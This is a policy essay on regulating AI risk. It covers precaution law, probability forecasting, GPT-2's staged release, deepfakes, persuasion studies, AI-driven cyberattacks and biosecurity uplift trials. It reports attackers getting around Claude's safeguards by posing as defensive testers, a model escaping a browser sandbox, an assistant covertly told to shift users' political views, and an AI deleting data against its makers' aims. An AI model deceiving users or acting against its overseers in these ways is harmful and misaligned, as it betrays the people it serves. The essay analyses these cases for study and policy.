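European judges have had to decide how plausible a risk must be before authorities can act on it. Their leading case on this, Pfizer Animal Health v Council (T-13/99), concerned antibiotics in animal feed. For years farmers had given livestock low doses to make them grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to people, leaving doctors without drugs they needed.

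*The Precautionary Principle* (2002), Olivier Segnana's article in the *German Law Journal*, describes a dispute over Denmark's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. Denmark's own veterinary laboratory accepted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using that class of drug. In July 1998 the European scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could pass to humans, but the committee replied that it added nothing new.

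In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban, accusing the Council of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

The court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in September 2002. Under the standard in its press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), authorities may not act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified, and may not aim for zero risk. But they need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a danger are fully apparent.

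Between those limits, the court held that scientists must assess the risk as thoroughly as time allows, and that politicians decide how much risk society should accept. Politicians may depart from the scientists' advice, but according to Segnana, their reasons must then be of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion they reject. The court also gave weight to the fact that resistance is virtually irreversible, and said that waiting for the harm to occur would defeat the purpose of the principle.

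The judges gave the Council broad discretion and looked for manifest errors, without deciding that it was right about the science. The ruling therefore shows how little evidence can be enough to make a ban lawful, but it doesn't settle how much is needed for a ban to be wise.

Suppose a European regulator had wanted to order OpenAI to keep Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions from the public, on the ground that criminals could use them to break into well-protected systems. Saying that nobody could rule this out would have been weak support on its own, since the same is true of many dangers. By September 2026, the regulator could also have cited Astra's escape from a well-protected browser and its use of unreported flaws. Nobody had shown how often criminals would get past the model's safeguards and succeed, but nobody had measured how much antibiotic resistance passed from livestock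 to people either.

The order would probably have met the court's standard of evidence. The main weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI itself ran most of the tests it reported. The court wants scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent, so the regulator would have needed outside experts to check the results. She would also have had to meet the European Commission's other conditions from 2000, including proportionality. Restricting a few functions is much easier to defend as proportionate than banning the whole model.

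In a companion case, Alpharma, the maker of another banned antibiotic, complained that the scientific committee had never given an opinion on its product. The court answered that the Council could treat a whole class of antibiotics alike because scientists already knew enough about related drugs. A regulator might similarly argue that evidence about one AI model justifies limits on similar ones. The comparison is only partly convincing, since two models with equal scores on a test can differ in their safeguards and in how they behave outside the test. The argument would best support a requirement to test every model above a certain level of ability.

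### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Unlike the Pfizer standard, an expected value calculation requires a probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that nobody has a usable probability for human extinction caused by AI. It considers three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an event by counting similar events in the past, as a car insurer does, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The remaining method is personal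 judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A fairly worried AI expert's estimate (12 per cent) was at least a hundred times that of a fairly relaxed forecaster (close to zero). Few participants changed their minds.

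A good record on ordinary questions also can't show whose estimates of rare risks to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is identical except that they never give a figure below 1 per cent. On a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. The second forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

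If one borrows two of these figures for the first table, the result depends on which is used. Expected value favours the early rule at 3 per cent but waiting at 0.38 per cent. Averaging the two groups would therefore hide a disagreement that affects the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates of the risk. They compare restricting freedom without that justification to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to make extinction more likely. That expectation is also a forecast, and it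 needs the same kind of support as the forecasts they reject.

Matthew Tokson, one of the three law professors who proposed licensing AI, answered them in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that their political principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without precise odds. He also thinks forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. They can break the risk of extinction into parts, estimate each from precedents and multiply the results. The fields where AI already surpasses people can help them judge whether it will do so in general. There are also recorded cases of AI working against its makers' aims, such as a program that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. Forecasters can estimate what happens to a species that meets a more capable one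 from the history of extinctions caused by humans and invasive animals.

A forecast based on precedents of this kind is more than a guess, but multiplying the probabilities of its parts does not make it precise. If a forecaster can say only that each of three parts has a probability between 10 and 50 per cent, given the ones before it, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. That is a range of more than a hundredfold, no narrower than the spread in the tournament. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. The tournament's AI experts gave much lower figures, so his claim depends heavily on which experts are asked and how.

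His method is more useful for misuse than for the extinction scenarios he defends. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a task, historians can count past attempts to use a weapon, and engineers can test whether a defence works. These figures will be inexact, but they come from the kind of event being estimated, whereas the fate of a native bird on an island with rats is very weak evidence about superintelligent machines. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker against estimates of misuse, though it still holds for the largest attacks, which have no precedent.

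Tokson concludes that governments should use maximin for AI because AI could cause a catastrophe of uncertain probability. This is the weakest step in his argument because, as the delayed vaccine shows, maximin supports regulation only if regulation could not itself lead to a catastrophe. He could have argued instead from expected value over a wide range of probabilities, which would support inexpensive rules such as basic safety duties without relying on the worst case alone.

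### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more damage a failure could do, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday and more attention to present harms. Price thought the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the warnings of leading AI scientists, and he saw no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk.

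The basic principle is sound because it follows from expected value. In the first table, the early rule was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was above 1.1 per cent. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the rule still reduced that loss to 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Both medians from the forecasting tournament would then be above the threshold, so the disagreement between the two groups would no longer affect the decision.

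Price adds, borrowing from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be well because missing a heart attack is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price infers that anyone who wants to set aside a warning of catastrophe from AI has to meet a much higher standard than those who issue it.

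Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on the other side, and their reasoning resembles the court's. The right comparison depends largely on the precaution. An extra month of tests is like keeping a patient in for observation, and weak evidence can justify it. A permanent ban on publishing open-weight models imposes a heavy loss on people who have done nothing wrong, so it needs much stronger evidence. Price's asymmetry also shrinks if the precaution could itself cause deaths, since either acting or failing to act might then be a disastrous mistake.

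Price's suggested level of safety is less convincing. He offers commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species. But a flight is a clear unit, repeated about 100,000 times a day, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The limit could apply to each model, each year or each conversation, with very different results. Nobody could show by testing that a new model carries a risk below one in 10 million, so a regulator who took the figure literally would have to forbid every new model. The slogan is useful for deciding which dangers to investigate, but not for deciding which restrictions would do more good than harm.

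Price's example of the space shuttle Challenger supports both sides of the argument about numbers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Official figures can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect. But the engineers based their rough estimate on knowledge of the parts, and it was good enough to act on. The night before the launch, the engineers who worked on the rocket's seals argued for a delay because of the cold. That precaution would have delayed the launch by a few days.

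### Evidence that would change minds

People who favour early rules should become less worried if careful trials showed that a model gave novices little help with a whole attack. The size of that change should depend on how often the trial would miss a dangerous model. Suppose a regulator initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If the trial catches four out of five dangerous models and raises no false alarms, a pass should lower her estimate to about 1 per cent, just under the threshold in the first table. If it catches only two out of five, her estimate should still be about 3 per cent, and she should still want the rule. So a reassuring result is persuasive only if the researchers can also show that their trial would have caught a dangerous model.

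Evidence about defences would also matter to them. If a city could show in a realistic exercise that it would detect and contain a new pathogen within days, the worst case would be less bad, and Price's own principle would require more evidence before acting. Records showing that an existing restriction had delayed vaccine research or the repair of software flaws would also be a reason to require more evidence.

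Another survey of experts would do little to persuade sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. They see more value in forecasts of specific milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, and in studies of how people perform real tasks with AI. A trial in which beginners completed the hard steps of an attack with a model's help, and failed without it, would replace a disputed probability with a measurement. Several near misses, in which police stopped attackers who had relied on a model, would show that some people want to try.

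Evidence about the cost of a rule may persuade more people than evidence about the danger. The 1.1 per cent threshold assumes a cost of 10. If a trial showed that a safeguard cost 1 and worked just as well, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent, and many people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe could support the same rule.

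## Whether past warnings about AI misuse came true

Nobody has a track record in forecasting AI catastrophes, but some forecasts of lesser AI misuse, which date back to at least 2018, are now old enough to check. Fake text and election deepfakes did appear, though later or on a smaller scale than many people had feared. Warnings about cyberattacks have been much more accurate.

### The language model OpenAI held back

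On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version for the time being, because of "concerns about malicious applications". It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

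OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give the field time to discuss the dangers. In May it settled on a staged release. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this left time between versions to study their risks and benefits. The versions grew from 124 million parameters in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In August OpenAI said it might still change its plan to release the fourth version if people used the third maliciously.

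When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported what it had learned over the previous nine months. People in a Cornell University survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code written for the purpose and no cases of anyone doing it.

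OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and fake text was hard to detect. Its detector caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's output. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2 and the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It would then flag 95 fake posts and 495 real ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be fake. The Harvard student who used GPT-2 to comment on Idaho's Medicaid programme fooled officials until he admitted it. A few others may have done the same and kept quiet, but widespread misuse would have been much harder to miss.

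Critics objected to the decision from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, said OpenAI could have handled the release much better and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

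According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several other researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part during 2019 without waiting for OpenAI to release it. One announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company.

### Clark's verdict five years later

By 2024 Clark had moved to Anthropic, and he looked back on the episode in an essay in his newsletter, *Import AI* (recommended in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and that the effects had been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models so far was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade web pages to make money.

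Clark attributed part of the error to a failure of imagination. He and his colleagues had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but few organisations have OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse became common only after companies built interfaces that anyone could use. OpenAI had also run too few experiments. It had compared fake news articles with real ones, which helped, but had not tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate someone online.

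He also suspected that withholding the model had backfired by making people want to build their own to prove OpenAI wrong. The restriction could not have lasted anyway, because training costs were falling quickly. He roughly estimated that a model that cost at most $100,000 to train in 2019 cost no more than $500 five years later. Willison put the later cost at about $20.

Clark saw the same precautionary reasoning in the AI policy debates of 2024. He had become wary of proposals such as licences for AI development, because forecasters are poor at judging when a misuse will arrive and how bad it will be, and because he thinks governments rarely give up powers.

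According to Fortune, OpenAI in effect conceded in a 2025 safety post that some of its critics had been right and that its fears about GPT-2 had proved overblown. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on GPT-2's staged release, accused the company of rewriting history.

Brundage makes a good case that OpenAI acted sensibly in 2019. The delay lasted nine months, did the public little harm and ended when the evidence was reassuring. But the episode is a poor precedent for stronger measures, because a 2019 law restricting every model as capable as GPT-2 would soon have covered systems that a student could train for the price of a textbook.

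### Fake content in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of political misinformation. After the US presidential election, they checked both forecasts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, using *WIRED* magazine's list of AI content from elections around the world.

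Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Someone had made Kamala Harris seem to slur her words by slowing down a video. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones.

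The cost comparison is convincing for a single fake, but less so for a campaign that needs thousands of different ones. Making 10,000 fakes tailored to different voters would cost $3 million at $300 each, but only $10,000 at $1 each. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that getting people to see false content has always been harder than making it, and that the people who believe it mostly agreed with the message already.

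In the best-known case of the year, a political consultant used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in calls telling people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The New Orleans magician who made the recording said it took him only 20 minutes, and it cost about $1. The consultant faced a $6 million fine. PolitiFact noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The fine may have deterred imitators, or the tactic may not have been worth repeating.

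Other reviews reached similar conclusions about the year as a whole. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) found that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective than most people had expected. In evidence to the British Parliament, The Alan Turing Institute said that there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the audience for this content largely shared the political views it expressed.

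These reviews cannot count fakes that nobody noticed, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their list may have many gaps. Fakes can also do harm without changing votes. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Even so, little evidence supports the forecast that fake content would swing elections in 2024.

### Persuasion in experiments

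Chatbots that argue with people pose a different threat from fake videos. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

The first half of his forecast has largely come true for written conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on more than 19,000 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid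 preparation and could win up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI also did better than experienced fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money. Both tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had long worked for. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and AI raised about 21 pence more.

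Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters mainly to volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. People can hardly inspect every claim when dozens arrive quickly.

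When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the political views of people who were using it for other things. They built an AI assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it, with the first four weeks for getting used to it.

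For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. To compare the results, the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum.

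| Treatment | Shift in the vote | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The interval for covert persuasion includes zero. But on a more sensitive three-question scale, the researchers detected a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

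Figures from Velez and colleagues help to explain this tenfold gap. After five weeks only a third of the group had discussed basic income with the assistant, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered the intended argument. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard it by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard the argument because of the instructions, or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The shortage of openings therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the gap, and the weaker effect of a passing remark explains a factor of five.

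A company could have its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would probably notice. Even the restrained version led people to rate the assistant as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, though, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. A shift of one point could decide a close election.

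Evidence from the American midterm elections in November 2026 also suggests that getting people's attention is the main obstacle. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Some also used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to persuade them and sometimes, as CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), to hear from more of them. In one campaign, 1.7 per cent of the voters contacted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted.

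Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending on AI advertisements but lost badly, and that polls had underestimated the Democrats. This is weaker evidence than the low response rate, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The low response rate also fits what Velez and colleagues found.

### Cyberattacks

The warnings about cyberattacks have the best record. In 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to remove the trade-off between the number of attacks and how well each was targeted. A criminal could send a crude email to a million people or a carefully researched one to a few, but researching a million people was too much work. If software did the research, a criminal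 could send well-targeted emails to all of them. They also expected some new kinds of attack.

Five years later, in early 2023, there was little public evidence of attacks run largely by AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported one in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few important decisions. The model's output also contained errors, such as reports of obtaining passwords that did not work.

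In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview convinced many people that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and showed that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. His company built the model and gains from its reputation, but others have measured rapid progress too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a forecast that is two years too early assumes a model eight times as capable as the one that exists on the predicted date.

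However, Amodei does not think governments should have gone beyond disclosure laws earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so stricter legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. A forecast can correctly identify a threat but be too imprecise for legislators to decide which safeguards to require.

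By autumn, government agencies were reporting attacks on a larger scale. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly an eightfold increase in the daily rate. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

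The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the British agency did not consider them novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the 2018 forecast that existing attacks would become cheaper and more numerous, but not its prediction of new kinds of attack. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for investing in defences.

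Even familiar attacks can overwhelm defences if there are enough of them. Suppose a country's organisations face 1,000 attempted break-ins a month and stop 95 per cent, so 50 succeed. If the attempts rise to 8,000 and the defences stay the same, 400 succeed. To get back to 50, the organisations would have to stop about 99.4 per cent. Good security practice may achieve that, but many hospitals and small firms do not follow it.

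### Why the record is hard to score

Of the warnings about GPT-2, the 2024 elections and cyberattacks, only the last appears to have come true. The other two were not necessarily false alarms, because a harm may fail to appear when a warning leads people to prevent it. Suppose a regulator thinks a warning has an even chance of being right. If it is right, harm is certain within a year unless safeguards stop it, which they do four times in five. If a year passes without harm, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the warning was right falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent (0.4/0.9). Without safeguards, a year without harm would have meant the warning was wrong.

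Prevention is a poor explanation for why the misuse predicted for GPT-2 did not soon follow. Others had copied the model before OpenAI completely removed its restriction in November 2019, and serious misuse still took years to arrive. Prevention at best partly explains why the 2024 elections saw less AI misuse than predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI and Google stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the US election near the end of the campaign, and the fine for the Biden call may have discouraged others. But anyone could still make a cheap fake, and propagandists had access to capable open-weight models. Nobody knows how many cyberattacks AI companies prevented by training their models to refuse harmful requests and by closing attackers' accounts.

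AI's role in an attack is also hard to establish. An investigator who finds a stolen password rarely knows whether a person or a model wrote the email used to steal it. Many of the Japanese breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's figures count all unauthorised access. Companies such as Anthropic can study how attackers use their own models but cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on a private computer. AI is also sometimes blamed when it wasn't used. Narayanan and Kapoor found that *WIRED*'s list included a video of a hired actor that somebody had mistaken for an AI fake.

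Vague warnings have a different problem: they can't be proved wrong. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it could "imagine" four kinds of misuse, without saying how soon they would happen or on what scale. A single fake review would confirm part of that list, even though ten years without any misuse would not refute it. Altman's warning of "very strange outcomes" is even harder to check. Reassurances can be just as vague. Someone who says that AI will not "fundamentally" change cybercrime can describe almost any increase as more of the same.

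A warning can be sound even if the harm never happens. If people give each of a set of dangers a 10 per cent chance and are right about the odds, about nine in ten will not occur. Precautions may still have been worthwhile in all ten cases if they imposed little burden and the harm would have been great. Critics would have a stronger case if forecasters repeatedly gave a 50 per cent chance to things that happened one time in ten. Most people who warned about AI misuse gave no figures, so nobody can check whether their odds were right.

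How accurate past warnings look also depends on which examples are chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor list repeated scares about political misinformation, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and image editing on phones in 2024. Amodei emphasises cyberattacks, where events have supported him. A fair count would include both, along with reassurances that proved wrong and harms that few people predicted, such as the low-grade web pages that surprised Clark.

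### What a fair test would record

Future warnings would be easier to judge if the people making them wrote down certain details in advance. A forecaster worried about attacks on hospitals might record the following (all the figures are invented):

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and scale | An attack stops at least ten hospitals from admitting patients for a full day |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
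| AI's role | Investigators' logs show that AI agents carried out most of the break-in |
| Baseline | Number of attacks of this size in each of the five years before the forecast |
| Probability with current safeguards | 20 per cent |
| Probability without them | 35 per cent |
| Judge | A security agency that sells no AI and did not make the forecast |

The two probabilities help when a warning may have prevented the attack it predicted. If hospitals improve their defences after the warning and no attack succeeds, the forecaster can't simply claim the credit, because she has already said how much difference she expects safeguards to make. Researchers can test that estimate separately, for example by comparing hospitals that adopted a safeguard early with similar ones that adopted it late.

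A judge can score a forecast of AI misuse by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no attack succeeds, a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 and one of 70 per cent scores 0.49. If an attack does succeed, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.09. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but scores from dozens of forecasts about fraud, breaches and fake videos would show whose warnings deserve attention.

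Forecasters should also say what experiment supports the warning and how the harm would reach people outside the laboratory. Clark regretted that no experiments backed OpenAI's list. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring both how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use and how well it persuades them. For phishing, this would mean counting the emails that get past spam filters and the people who open them, in addition to testing how convincing a model's emails are.

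Someone has to collect baseline data before the harm occurs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it asked governments to monitor AI's effects and the progress of its abilities more systematically, the only recommendation that Clark still fully supported in 2024. Japan's regulator could tell that October 2026 was unusual only because it had also counted the breaches in the spring.

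## Evidence on biological weapons, a harm that has not happened

No one is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so people who warn of one cannot check their forecasts against past incidents, as those who warned about cyberattacks can with monthly counts of breaches. A single successful attack could kill millions, so waiting for the first one is not an acceptable way to test these forecasts.

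This is why the three positions differ more sharply over biological weapons than over any other misuse. Supporters of early rules would act before any attack, while people who want evidence first have only indirect evidence. Much of the argument is therefore about how to interpret a few studies of uplift, the measured improvement in someone's ability to do a task when they use AI rather than the tools they had before.

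| Kind of evidence, weakest first | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether a model answers expert questions correctly | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Planning exercises | Whether people write better attack plans with a model | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trials | Whether novices get further with real equipment | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, wanting to do harm |
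| Intelligence on intent | Whether anyone wants to try | Whether they would succeed |

Intelligence on whether anyone intends to use biological weapons is often limited, but it is the only evidence here about motive, so even a perfect laboratory trial could not replace it.

### Tests of knowledge

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions on practical laboratory problems, 172 of which need images, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For each question, a person or model has to pick every true statement from a list, so with six statements a random guess is right one time in 64.

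*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities. But the experts could not consult colleagues, which a virologist with a real problem would do.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could use AI models to solve difficult biology problems. The 57 participants worked at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had been scored on four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four.

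The result depends heavily on a small group of ten people without a scientific background, who answered the written and multiple-choice questions both with and without AI. The models also often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models.

### Attack plans on paper

In a planning exercise, volunteers write a plan for an attack and experts judge whether it would work. The first controlled studies were reassuring. In 2024, the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). In an OpenAI study of 100 people that year, GPT-4 improved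 accuracy only slightly compared with the internet, and the difference could have been due to chance (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

Both results are now dated. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and its 15 teams were probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much larger exercise on an unreleased frontier model. They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training and assigned 139 to biological weapons. Each of those participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. One group had only the internet and another had the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model.

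The team found no material uplift for biological weapons. It did find uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, so it added safeguards and retested the model until the uplift fell below the team's limits. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. This strict test produces few false alarms, but it could miss a model that helps people start a plan and does little to improve an existing one.

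Experts also judged that the model's instruction reached expert level in 19 per cent of the biological plans written with its help. Good instruction evidently did not make the plans much better. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are only experts' estimates of what would have happened.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work involved in building a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups, who worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous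 answers. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

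The finding is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the AI group. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

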